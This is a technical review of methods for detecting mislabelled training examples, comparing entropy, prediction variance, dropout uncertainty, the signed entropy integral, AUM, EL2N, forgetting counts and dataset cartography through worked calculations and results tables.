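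They later used the stochastic gradient descent runs to test the previously untestable hypothesis, and the result went against it. At epoch 200, mean complexity was 0.0039 in runs with 20% label noise and 0.0004 in clean runs, so the networks trained on noisy labels remained slightly less certain after fitting all the labels. Even the correctly labelled images in the noisy runs had a mean complexity of 0.0026. Part of the difference arises because the clean runs had fitted all their labels about a hundred epochs earlier and had since become more confident. At equal training loss, the noisy runs had only 1.2 to 1.8 times the complexity of the clean ones.

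### Finding wrong labels without using them

Someone looking for wrong labels could ignore the given labels and rank examples by how uncertain the network's predictions are or how much they change during training. Baygorrea and Gomes computed five such scores from the recorded outputs. Three are averages over epochs of the entropy, the largest probability, and the margin between the two largest probabilities. The fourth is prediction variance, here the variance of each class's probability over epochs, averaged over the ten classes. The fifth is the share of epochs in which the top prediction changed. The table compares these scores with the average loss on the given label. It gives AUROCs under symmetric noise, averaged over ten seeds, for scores computed over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs.

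| Noise rate | Epochs | Entropy | Largest probability | Top-two margin | Prediction variance | Prediction changes | Loss on given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 0.687 | 0.619 | 0.554 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 25 | 0.838 | 0.883 | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.884 | 0.999 |
| 20% | 50 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 0.913 | 0.969 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 10 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.656 | 0.518 | 0.549 | 0.999 |
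| 40% | 25 | 0.751 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.996 |
| 40% | 50 | 0.730 | 0.786 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.876 | 0.990 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.445 | 0.556 | 0.997 |
| 60% | 25 | 0.679 | 0.726 | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.775 | 0.980 |
| 60% | 50 | 0.656 | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.875 | 0.806 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.598 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.438 | 0.572 | 0.977 |
| 80% | 25 | 0.588 | 0.612 | 0.620 | 0.480 | 0.657 | 0.846 |
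| 80% | 50 | 0.571 | 0.587 | 0.588 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.722 |

The loss separates wrong labels from correct ones best early in training, when the network has learned the classes and its predictions differ from most wrong labels. With 20% noise and nothing memorised, a correct label would have a loss of about 0.22 and a wrong one about 3.81. At 80% noise, these losses would be 1.61 and 2.42, so variation between images can hide more of the difference. The loss separates the labels less well over longer windows, because they include epochs in which the network has already memorised wrong labels. At 80% noise, it has memorised half of them by epoch 23, and the AUROC falls from 0.977 over 10 epochs to 0.722 over 50.

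Prediction variance needs the longer window because it detects mislabelled images by how much their predictions change as the network memorises them. In the first ten epochs, the network still predicts the true class for most mislabelled images. At 60% and 80% noise, the AUROC in this period is below 0.5, meaning that clean images varied more than mislabelled ones, probably because the probabilities of their given labels were already rising. Over 50 epochs at 20% noise, a typical mislabelled image's probability for its given label rises from about 0.02 to nearly 1, while a clean image's rises only from 0.8 to nearly 1. At 80% noise, a clean image starts at 0.2 and has almost as far to rise as a mislabelled one, which starts at 0.09, so the AUROC is only 0.589.

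Counting prediction changes also works only after memorisation has begun, because a mislabelled image's top prediction usually changes when the network memorises its label. At 80% noise, this score is the best of the five over 25 and 50 epochs, but its AUROC is only about 0.66.

Entropy, largest probability and margin are the best of the five measures in the first ten epochs. They improve up to epoch 25, then mostly stop improving or get worse, because the later epochs add outputs in which the network is confident about both groups. The margin does better than entropy over the longer windows at every noise rate. In the calculation for the mislabelled dog at 20% noise, the margin falls from 0.78 to zero when "dog" and "cat" become equally probable, while entropy has risen by only 0.22 nats.

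Over ten epochs at 20% noise, the loss reaches an AUROC of 0.999, and no label-free score matches this at any window. The best label-free score and window also depend on the noise rate, which someone with an uncorrected dataset would not know. These results come from easy images, though. A network reaches 97% test accuracy on MNIST within six epochs even with 20% of the labels wrong, so few clean images are hard enough to have a high loss.

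### What happened to the entropy of mislabelled examples

Mean entropy over the training set fell at every noise rate, but this does not show whether entropy rose for the mislabelled examples. At 20% noise, clean examples outnumber mislabelled ones four to one, and the calculated fall in entropy for the clean examples outweighs the rise for the mislabelled ones. At 80% noise, mislabelled examples dominate the mean, but the calculated rise in their entropy is less than 0.002 nats.

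At 100% noise, every example is mislabelled, so the overall mean is also the mean for mislabelled examples. But the calculation predicts no rise in entropy at this noise level, because the network starts at the formula's entropy peak, with a probability of one ninth on the given label and on each of the eight other wrong classes.

Baygorrea and Gomes plot mean entropy only for the whole training set, in their appendix, and separate clean from mislabelled examples only for complexity. At 20% noise, the complexity of mislabelled examples peaked at epoch 3.8 and then fell, but this does not show whether their entropy rose or fell. In the calculation, the dog's complexity drops from 0.247 to 0.187 while its entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.21. Its complexity would also drop if its entropy fell towards zero.

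At the complexity peak, the published mean entropy was 1.07 nats with 20% noise (around epoch 4) and 1.45 nats with 40% noise (around epoch 6). These values are close to the 0.94 and 1.55 nats calculated for a network that has learned the classes and the noise rate but memorised nothing. A network that was 98% sure of the true class would have had a mean entropy of about 0.14 nats, so the larger rise calculated for a network that starts out overconfident does not apply to the measured network.

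It is also clear that the entropy of mislabelled examples fell a long way by the end of training. Entropy cannot be negative, so its mean over mislabelled examples is at most the overall mean divided by the noise rate. At epoch 200, this bound is below 0.2 nats at every noise rate. At 80% noise, it is at most 1.43 nats by about epoch 32, well below the 2.26 nats at which memorisation should begin. At 20% and 40% noise, the calculation predicts a visible rise before this fall, but these averages are not enough to tell whether it happened. Li and colleagues did plot mislabelled and correctly labelled examples separately, for medical images.

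## Entropy and prediction variance on photographs and medical images

Photographs and medical images are harder to classify than handwritten digits, and networks take longer to become certain about them. For much of training, mislabelled images have higher entropy than clean ones. It is less clear whether their entropy rises, as in the calculation for a single mislabelled dog, or only falls more slowly, because researchers have grouped the images in different ways and some measured a kind of uncertainty other than entropy.

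### Correct and incorrect predictions on CIFAR-10

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative Label Correction via Entropy Thresholding*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise and plotted the mean entropy of its predictions over time. Entropy started near its maximum, because an untrained network's output is close to uniform, and fell towards zero as the network fitted the labels. It fell faster for predictions that matched the true label than for those that didn't, so the gap between the two widened at first and later closed.

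These groups are divided by whether the network predicts an image's true class, not by whether its label is clean. A dog mislabelled as a cat is in the correct group while the network still classifies it as a dog, and moves to the incorrect group when the network starts to predict "cat". The incorrect group also contains clean images that the network misclassifies, which are common early in training.

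This grouping would hide a rise in entropy even if every mislabelled image had one. In the calculation for 20% symmetric noise, the dog's entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.21 nats while the network still predicts "dog", and has fallen to 1.16 by the time the prediction changes. So the rise happens entirely in the correct group, where clean images outnumber mislabelled ones by at least four to one. After the image joins the incorrect group, its entropy only falls. Because new images would join with an entropy of about 1.16, that group's mean can fall slowly even while the entropy of each image in it falls quickly.

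Wu and colleagues then counted the predictions with an entropy below 1.0. The number of correct ones rose sharply and stayed high, while the number of incorrect ones stayed low at first and grew as the network fitted the wrong labels. They used this to correct labels during training, with two networks replacing each other's labels wherever their predictions have low entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, this raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 84.3%. The method treats low entropy as a sign that the prediction is right, not that the given label is wrong. Until the network begins to memorise the wrong label, a confident prediction of "dog" is equally likely to be right for a dog labelled "dog" and for one labelled "cat".

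### Why variance can be low when entropy is high

Shin and colleagues measured loss and prediction variance, rather than entropy, separately for clean and mislabelled images. They trained a 25-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (100,000 photographs in 200 classes), with 40% of the labels wrong in each dataset. At epoch 50 under symmetric noise, most clean images had a low loss and a relatively high variance, while most mislabelled images had a high loss and a variance close to zero.

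The probability of a wrong given label stays tiny, so its variance across epochs is close to zero, but the network can still be very uncertain about the image. With 100 classes and 40% noise, a network that has learned only the classes gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class about 0.004. This output has an entropy of 2.51 nats, more than half the maximum of 4.61. If the probability of a wrong given label alternates between 0.002 and 0.008 from epoch to epoch, its variance is about 0.00001. If a clean image's probability alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, its variance is 0.04, thousands of times larger. The mislabelled image therefore has high entropy and high loss but almost no variance.

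Under pair-flip noise, which Shin and colleagues call asymmetric, clean and mislabelled images overlapped in both loss and variance. This is expected. At 40% noise, a network that has learned only the classes gives a probability of 0.6 to the true class and 0.4 to the usual wrong one, so a clean image has a loss of 0.51 and a mislabelled one 0.92. Under symmetric noise with 100 classes, the corresponding losses are 0.51 and 5.51. The variances should hardly differ under pair-flip noise, because when only two classes have any probability, their probabilities are p and 1 − p, which vary by exactly the same amount.

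The results changed little after epoch 10, even late in training. This suggests the network memorised few of the wrong labels, because memorisation would have moved mislabelled images into the low-loss group. This DenseNet was the smallest of the four networks they compared on CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise. With ordinary training, it reached 45.3% test accuracy, while the much larger ResNet-50 reached 29.8%. They attribute the ResNet-50's lower accuracy to severe overfitting. Their measurements are therefore useful for studying the period before memorisation but provide little information about the switch from the true class to the wrong label.

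*Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022), which used the photographs of Caltech-256, appears to contradict them. It found that the probability of the given label had a lower mean but a higher variance for mislabelled images, especially in the second half of training. The paper plots averages over 1,000 images, so this variance is probably the spread between images at one epoch, not the change in one image's probability between epochs. This spread is widest when the network has memorised some wrong labels and not others. On MNIST, the variance over epochs detected wrong labels well only after memorisation had begun, which fits the near-zero values in the DenseNet experiments.

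Shin and colleagues improved training by using loss and variance together, as neither was enough by itself. They first excluded images whose labels looked wrong, then gave the rest different weights. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, equal weights gave 57.1% test accuracy. Favouring images with both a low loss and a high variance raised it to 59.5%, while favouring low loss alone lowered it to 52.4% and favouring high variance alone lowered it to 55.7%.

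### Uncertainty estimated with dropout

A softmax output comes from a single set of weights. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps dropout on during prediction and runs each image through the network several times. Each pass switches off different units, so the outputs differ. One can average the entropies of these outputs or measure how much they vary.

*Uncertainty Based Detection and Relabeling of Noisy Image Labels* (Köhler, Autenrieth and Beluch, 2019) combined dropout with an ensemble of separately trained networks. Five convolutional networks each processed every CIFAR-10 training image 25 times, giving 125 outputs per image. With 40% symmetric noise, the networks predicted the true class for 80% of the mislabelled images at around epoch 15, but eventually predicted every wrong label. The mean standard deviation of the outputs fell briefly, then rose as the predictions for mislabelled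 images switched to the wrong labels.

This is the clearest rise in uncertainty measured in these experiments, but it is a rise in disagreement between networks, not in entropy. Suppose that three of the networks still give a mislabelled image 98% for "dog", and two have already switched to 98% for "cat". Each network's output has an entropy of only about 0.14, yet the networks disagree sharply. It is also unclear which images the average covers. Köhler and colleagues describe it as covering all training images in their text, but only the correctly classified ones in the figure's caption. If newly memorised images count as correctly classified, adding them could raise the average without any change in the other images.

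Disagreement worked well for finding a small number of wrong labels. About 94% of the 5,000 images with the most uncertain predictions were mislabelled, compared with 40% of the whole training set, but these made up fewer than a quarter of the 20,000 wrong labels. Köhler and colleagues corrected the wrong labels they had found and repeated the process. The mislabelled share of the 5,000 most uncertain images fell to 90%, 80% and then 63%. After four rounds, 3,671 wrong labels remained, and test accuracy had risen from 77.3% to 84.7%. When they instead replaced the labels with the networks' own predictions, 10,773 wrong labels remained and test accuracy did not improve.

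Without dropout, the ensemble was good at picking out mislabelled images for only an epoch or two. A single network with dropout was less accurate at its peak than the ensemble. Only an ensemble with dropout was both accurate and slow to deteriorate.

Scott, Luo and Ho (2026), in *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, got a very different result in federated learning, where several parties train one shared network without pooling their data. Each of ten parties held part of CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and between two and eight of them had 20% to 60% of their labels flipped at random. The average entropy over 20 dropout passes had an AUROC of 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and 0.50 on SVHN, which is chance. Disagreement between the passes did no better. The loss on the given label reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on SVHN.

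They explain this by the network's continued confidence about what each image shows, but there is a more basic reason. They scored images in a validation split of each party's data, which the network had not trained on. If the flips are random, neither such an image nor the network's output for it depends on whether its label was flipped, so a score that ignores the labels must perform at chance. Entropy can find a random labelling error only if the network has trained on the wrong label and begun to fit it. In Köhler and colleagues' experiment, the networks had trained on the scored images.

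The same federated experiment included images with added noise and correct labels. Average entropy detected these with an AUROC of 0.67 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the loss at 0.64. So entropy responds to images that are hard to read, which is a problem when using it to find wrong labels.

Xu, Niu and colleagues, in *USDNL*, make the same objection in principle, that a confident prediction does not show that a label is right, because the label may differ from the prediction. They therefore propose selecting clean examples by adding a multiple of the dropout entropy to the loss on the given label. They then argue that entropy and loss rise and fall together on clean examples that the network has learned, so their final method drops the entropy term and uses only the loss from one dropout pass. Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination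 with Uncertainty Quantification*, keep measures such as entropy. They feed these, along with averages over dropout passes, into confident learning, a method that looks for given labels with unusually low probabilities. This found label errors more accurately than ordinary confident learning on four image datasets, but the method still compares the prediction with the given label.

Dropout also changes what the network memorises. Goel and Chen (2021), in *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, added it to every layer of small convolutional networks and trained them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 35% label noise, and on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with natural labelling errors. The networks with dropout had better test accuracy on all three datasets, and most of their layers had more units that hardly responded to any image. In one layer of the MNIST network,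 51% of units were like this with dropout, compared with 9% without. An uncertainty curve measured with dropout may therefore differ from that of the same network trained without it.

### Entropy curves for skin, retina and prostate images

The most direct comparison of clean and mislabelled images comes from Li and colleagues. They used three medical datasets: 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes, 1,200 images of the retina in five grades of diabetic damage, and patches from prostate biopsies in four classes. They corrupted between 10% and 50% of the labels, then trained CLIP for 150 epochs. CLIP is a network pretrained on a very large collection of images and captions, and it classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a dermoscopic image showing melanoma".

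Li and colleagues plot entropy for one true class at a time, separating correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones. Early in training, the two groups had similar entropy. Later, entropy fell steadily for the correctly labelled images but stayed high for the mislabelled ones. The same pattern appeared for moles, melanomas, the mildest and most severe grades of retinal damage, and benign and cancerous prostate tissue. Li and colleagues do not report a rise in entropy for the mislabelled images.

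A mole mislabelled "melanoma" and a correctly labelled mole that was hard to learn had nearly indistinguishable entropy curves. This agrees with the calculation, in which a hard clean example can have exactly the same entropy curve as a mislabelled one. The difference was in whether the predictions agreed with the given labels. Predictions for easy clean images matched their labels from early on, and those for hard clean images began to match during training. Predictions for mislabelled images usually continued to contradict their labels.

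### The signed entropy integral

Li and colleagues combine entropy and agreement in one number. For an image with given label y and output p, the signed entropy is

S(p, y) = H(p) if y is the most probable class, and −H(p) otherwise.

The signed entropy integral (SEI) is the sum of S over all training epochs. A mislabelled image that the network never memorises has a negative S at every epoch, so its SEI is strongly negative. A hard clean image has a negative S at first and a positive S after the network learns it.

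Oddly, this score is more negative when a network narrowly disagrees with a label than when it disagrees confidently. For an image labelled "cat", a network that gives 98% to "dog" contributes only −0.14, while one that is split almost evenly between the two but slightly favours "dog" contributes about −0.7. The loss, by contrast, is larger for the confident disagreement. The method probably works anyway because entropy in these runs was high for most mislabelled images.

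Li and colleagues set a cutoff for the score using images whose labels are certainly wrong. Before training, they pick a random 1/(K + 1) of the images, where K is the number of classes, and give them a label from a made-up extra class, such as "other lesions". The average SEI of these images becomes the cutoff, and any image below it counts as mislabelled. This relabelling adds label noise, since a fifth of the prostate images get the extra label. If half of the remaining labels are wrong, 60% of all labels in the run are wrong.

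The cutoff is the average score of the relabelled images, so about half of them score above it. If ordinary mislabelled images scored like them, the method would miss about half of the errors. On prostate images with 50% noise, it caught roughly 84% of the errors, judging by its published F1 score and false alarm rates, so ordinary mislabelled images must score lower. This may be because the extra label appears on images of every class and is common enough for the network to predict it sooner than it predicts any particular wrong label. Halving or doubling the number of relabelled images changed F1 by less than one point.

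F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are mislabelled) and recall (the share of mislabelled images that are flagged). It depends heavily on the noise rate τ. Flagging every image gives an F1 of 2τ/(1 + τ), which is 66.7% when half of the labels are wrong. The table gives the F1 of SEI in per cent, with the best of ten other methods in brackets.

| Images | Noise pattern | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
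|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Symmetric | 50.4 (48.7) | 74.8 (72.6) | 83.9 (82.7) |
| Skin | Confusion-based | 47.8 (43.0) | 67.3 (66.0) | 79.9 (71.4) |
| Retina | Symmetric | 45.2 (39.7) | 63.4 (60.9) | 78.2 (75.8) |
| Retina | Confusion-based | 46.6 (42.6) | 62.8 (56.5) | 73.0 (66.8) |
| Prostate | Symmetric | 72.6 (69.2) | 81.5 (76.0) | 81.2 (77.2) |
| Prostate | Confusion-based | 73.2 (61.3) | 81.9 (72.3) | 81.9 (76.5) |
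| Flagging every image | Any | 18.2 | 46.2 | 66.7 |

In the confusion-based pattern, wrong labels go more often to the classes that a reference network confuses with the true one. Li and colleagues apply an exponential to the entries of the confusion table, so how much more often depends on whether the entries are proportions or counts. With proportions, the most likely wrong class gets at most 2.7 times as many labels as the least likely, and the noise is close to symmetric. With counts, nearly all the wrong labels for a given true class go to one other class.

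SEI beat the other methods in every cell, although sometimes by only one or two points. AUM, which tracks the margin between the score of the given label and the highest other score, was usually second best. At low noise rates, none of the methods is accurate enough to delete data without a human check. For skin images at 10% symmetric noise, an F1 of 50.4% with a recall of 80% would mean a precision of 37%, so more than six in ten flagged images would have correct labels.

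Li and colleagues also report that F1 on the prostate images stays near 80% at noise rates up to 80%, and take this as a sign of robustness. However, flagging every image would give an F1 of 82.4% at 70% noise and 88.9% at 80% noise. SEI did worse, scoring between 79.9% and 81.8% at those two rates. With four classes and 80% symmetric noise, each wrong label is more common within a class than the true one, so a network cannot learn the true classes from the labels.

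Two tests used real labelling errors. For chest X-rays, Li and colleagues compared labels extracted from written reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. SEI reached an F1 of 83.6%, against 80.3% for AUM. On CIFAR-100N, where human annotators relabelled CIFAR-100 and got about 40% of the labels wrong, SEI reached 81.4%. The next best method, which uses each image's neighbours and needs no training run, reached 79.2%, and AUM reached 74.5%. Flagging every label as wrong would give about 57%. SEI's lead was modest in both tests, which are more realistic than tests with randomly flipped labels because the errors probably depend on the image.

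### The signed score after memorisation

A sign that depends on agreement has an obvious weakness. Once the network memorises a wrong label, its prediction agrees with that label, and the image begins to collect positive values. For the dog labelled "cat" at 20% symmetric noise, the calculated values are:

| Probability of "cat" | Top prediction | Entropy (nats) | Signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
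| 0.02 | dog | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.30 | dog | 1.21 | −1.21 |
| just under 0.45 | dog | 1.16 | −1.16 |
| just over 0.45 | cat | 1.16 | +1.16 |
| 0.90 | cat | 0.41 | +0.41 |
| 0.99 | cat | 0.06 | +0.06 |

With the same timetable as in the calculation and one value added per unit of time, the values for the dog image sum to about −4.9 between the start of memorisation and the point where its prediction flips. Later values are positive, and they bring the sum back to zero when "cat" has a probability of about 0.83. Any image that the network memorises quickly could therefore end with a positive score.

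The ranking lasts longer than the sign. A correctly labelled dog accumulates positive values throughout training, and is about 8.2 ahead of the mislabelled dog when the prediction for the mislabelled one flips. The lead then shrinks to about 5.6 because the mislabelled dog has higher entropy for a while. After that, both dogs add nearly equal amounts, so the lead stays about the same. On this calculation, memorisation removes about a third of the gap, and further training changes it little. Scores that use only late epochs, however, should lose nearly all their ability to separate the two.

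Li and colleagues ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method, and the results are mostly consistent with this. The next table gives F1 at 50% confusion-based noise.

| Score | Skin | Retina | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy summed without a sign | 63.7 | 61.1 | 65.9 |
| Signed entropy at epoch 75 only | 68.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Signed entropy at epoch 150 only | 63.2 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
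| Signed entropy summed over epochs 1–75 | 73.8 | 66.5 | 76.1 |
| Signed entropy summed over all epochs | 79.9 | 73.0 | 81.9 |

Without the sign, entropy does no better than flagging every image (66.7%). Signed entropy does worse at the last epoch than at epoch 75, here and at every other noise rate tested, as one would expect if the network had memorised more wrong labels by the end. For prostate images at 10% noise, its score falls from 57.4% to 41.7%.

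They also summed the signed entropy over windows of 50 epochs on the prostate images. The first 50 epochs gave an F1 of 75.3%. Every window that began at epoch 20 or later gave between 49.9% and 56.8%, close to the 50% expected from flagging half of the images at random. So the first 20 epochs seem to matter most. However, including epochs 76 to 150 in the full sum raised F1 by almost six points, although windows from that period were almost useless alone. This may be because F1 depends on the cutoff as well as the ranking, and the average of the relabelled images is a poor cutoff for a short window.

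Training for longer did not clearly weaken the full score. On prostate images, F1 was 81.3% after 100 epochs, 81.9% after 150 and 81.0% after 200. This is a weak test of whether memorisation harms the score, because Li and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 75 and again at epoch 115. They say they kept all other settings fixed. If that includes this schedule, the last 50 epochs of the longest run used a learning rate of 0.00001, too low for much more memorisation. A learning rate ten times the default, which would speed up memorisation, lowered F1 to 77.0%, but it could also have harmed what the network learned about the classes. Nobody has yet tested the score on a network that trains until it has memorised all its wrong labels.

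### Why these entropy curves do not rise

The entropy gap between mislabelled and clean images agrees well with the calculation, but the rise does not appear in the entropy curves of Wu and colleagues or of Li and colleagues. The gap appears as long as the entropy of clean images falls first.

Averaging could hide the rise in entropy even if every mislabelled image had one. The dog's calculated entropy stays an average of 0.15 nats above its starting value for 6.2 units of time. If a network starts memorising the wrong labels at times spread evenly over 60 units, only about a tenth of the mislabelled images are in this phase at any time. They raise the group's mean by less than 0.02 nats, while the images already memorised lower it by far more. The mean would then stay level or fall, much like the curves of Li and colleagues.

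The calculated rise also depends on the noise rate. It is only 0.04 nats, from 1.24 to 1.28, for four classes with 50% symmetric noise, but 0.42 nats for seven classes with 10% noise. The rise would therefore be most likely to be visible in a plot of skin images at the lowest noise rate.

Pretraining and the length of training probably affect how much of the entropy curve a run covers. Wu and colleagues' network fitted all its labels, so its entropy fell to zero for every group. Li and colleagues started with a network that already had useful features and trained it gently. At the end, its predictions for most mislabelled images still disagreed with the given labels, so its entropy may have stayed high and level because memorisation had not finished. In *Implicit to Explicit Entropy Regularization*, Marrium, Mahmood and Bennamoun (2024) trained only three new layers on top of a pretrained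 vision transformer, using CIFAR-100 with noisy labels. Mean entropy fell over 100 epochs while validation accuracy improved. Entropy can therefore fall as a network learns the classes, so a fall alone does not show memorisation.

A better plot would line up the images by the epoch at which each prediction switches to the wrong label, and average the entropy before and after that point. It would need only outputs that these experiments already record.

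## Detecting wrong labels from loss, margin and confidence over training

A score that compares the network's output with the given label uses much more information about whether that label is wrong than entropy does. Suppose that 20% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, and that an image shows a dog with 98% probability and each other class with about 0.2%. Given only the image, the chance that its label is wrong is 20%. If the label is "dog", the chance drops to 0.06%. If the label is "cat", it rises to 93%. Entropy is the same in both cases until the network starts to fit the wrong label. The loss on the given label differs from the start, so on MNIST its average over the first ten epochs separated wrong labels from correct ones almost perfectly at 20% noise.

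### Five scores on two invented images

Most detection scores summarise how the network's output for one example changes during training. We can compare them using two photographs of dogs, a clean one labelled "dog" and a mislabelled one labelled "cat". The table gives the network's probabilities for its three classes, dog, cat and fish, after each of six epochs.

| Epoch | Clean image (label "dog") | Mislabelled image (label "cat") |
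|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |

The outputs are identical for three epochs. The network then starts to fit the wrong label, no longer fits it at epoch 5, and fits it again at epoch 6.

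**Small-loss selection** treats the examples with the lowest current loss as clean. At epoch 3 the loss is 0.11 for the clean image and 3.00 for the mislabelled one. By epoch 6 the losses are 0.02 and 0.22, and the mislabelled image could pass for a clean one that the network has nearly learned. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, therefore discard high-loss examples from early in training. They train two networks, and each picks the low-loss part of every batch for the other to learn from, because a network that trained on its own selection would reinforce its own mistakes. In epoch T, each network keeps a share

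R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

of the batch, where τ is the noise rate. At 40% noise, that is 80% of the batch in epoch 5 and 60% from epoch 10 onwards. The formula needs the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. On MNIST with 45% pair-flip noise, their method reached 87.6% test accuracy, against 56.5% for ordinary training.

**The area under the margin (AUM)** comes from Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. The margin at epoch t is the score of the given label y minus the highest score of any other class, and the AUM is its average over T epochs:

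AUM = (1/T) Σ_t [z_y(t) − max_{k≠y} z_k(t)].

Because softmax turns score differences into probability ratios, each margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the given label's probability to that of the most probable other label. For the clean image, the margin rises from 0.51 to 4.59 and averages 2.90. For the mislabelled image, the six margins are −0.51, −2.08, −2.89, 0.22, −0.69 and 2.08, which average −0.65. Averaging matters because single margins fluctuate. When Pleiss and colleagues plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 image, they crossed several times, but the running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

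**EL2N** ("error L2 norm") is the length of the vector p − y, where p is the predicted probabilities and y is the label, averaged over several networks early in training. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, used ten networks with different random starts. Removing an example from a training step changes how fast the loss on any other example falls, and they showed that this change is at most a constant times the size of the removed example's gradient. If the derivatives of the class scores are similar in size and roughly perpendicular to each other, the gradient's size is proportional to the length of p − y. At epoch 3, this length is √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.12 for the clean image and √(0.90² + 0.95² + 0.05²) = 1.31 for the mislabelled one. The maximum is √2, about 1.41.

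Paul and colleagues wanted to find the examples worth keeping, so they treated a high score as a good sign. They could drop the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing test accuracy. But after they shuffled the labels of 10% of the images, images with changed labels tended to score higher than before, and the best small training subset left out many of the highest-scoring images as well as low-scoring ones. They also tried three scores that ignore the label, including how far the output is from uniform. Training subsets chosen with these scores were not significantly better than random ones.

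A **forgetting event** occurs when the prediction goes from matching the given label to not matching it. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) introduced counting these events for each example. The clean image has none and the mislabelled one has one, at epoch 5. If training had stopped after epoch 3, the network would never have predicted "cat" for the mislabelled image, and Toneva and colleagues rank such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. When they changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the most forgotten images were mislabelled, and no mislabelled image was "unforgettable", meaning learned and never forgotten.

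The count is coarse, though. With the original labels, 31% of CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable in all five runs, so they all score zero. A mislabelled image that the network memorises late and then retains would also score zero.

Swayamdipta and colleagues' **dataset cartography** uses two numbers for each example. Confidence is the average probability of the given label (the "true label" in their formulas) over the epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. The clean image has a confidence of 0.85 and a variability of 0.17, and the mislabelled one has 0.34 and 0.25. They plotted the two numbers against each other for four language datasets and found that examples with low confidence and low variability were often labelling errors.

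"Dataset Cartography" flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank to fill in, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples. Confidence alone gave an F1 of 100%, and variability alone gave 70%. Half the test set was flipped, so calling every example flipped would have given 67%. The perfect score also overstates how well the method works, because the flipped examples were all ones that the network had found easy. A more realistic test used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with its original labels. Two of the researchers relabelled 100 examples without seeing the classifier's predictions. Of the 50 that it had flagged, 76% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the other 50.

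The next table shows the invented images' scores, first for a run that stops after epoch 3 and then for the full run.

| Score | Clean, 3 epochs | Mislabelled, 3 epochs | Clean, 6 epochs | Mislabelled, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Loss at the last epoch | 0.11 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AUM | 1.83 | −1.83 | 2.90 | −0.65 |
| EL2N at the last epoch | 0.12 | 1.31 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
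| Forgetting events | 0 | never learned | 0 | 1 |
| Confidence | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Variability | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Entropy and variability rank the mislabelled image as the more suspicious of the two only after memorisation has begun. The loss and EL2N at the last epoch work best before memorisation, and most of the difference between the images disappears from them afterwards. AUM and confidence keep much of the difference because they are averages that include the early epochs.

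Scores based on loss, margin or confidence cannot in principle distinguish a mislabelled image from a hard but correctly labelled one, because the network's predictions differ from the given label in both cases early in training.

### The 2025 benchmark

The original papers compared their scores on different datasets and with different measures. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, put 25 detection methods through the same tests in October 2025. They describe most methods by three choices:

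- **Where the outputs come from.** An in-sample method uses a network that trained on the example. An out-of-sample method splits the data into parts and scores each part with a network that trained on the others.
- **How to compare an output with the label.** The options are the loss, a bounded relative of the loss called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the margin, and a simple check of whether the top prediction differs from the label.
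- **How to combine the epochs.** One can use the last epoch alone, average the comparisons over all epochs, or average the probabilities first and make a single comparison at the end. Pickler and colleagues also tried averaging the network's weights, recording the first epoch at which the prediction matched the label, and clustering the training curves.

In these terms, small-loss selection uses the loss at the last epoch, AUM is the average margin, and cartography's confidence gives the same ranking as the loss computed from average probabilities. The benchmark does not include EL2N, forgetting events or variability.

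The scheme also led the researchers to combinations they had not seen in earlier work. One averages the probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin. For the invented mislabelled image, the average probabilities are 0.55 for "dog" and 0.34 for "cat", so the margin is ln(0.34/0.55), or −0.48. For the clean image it is 2.30.

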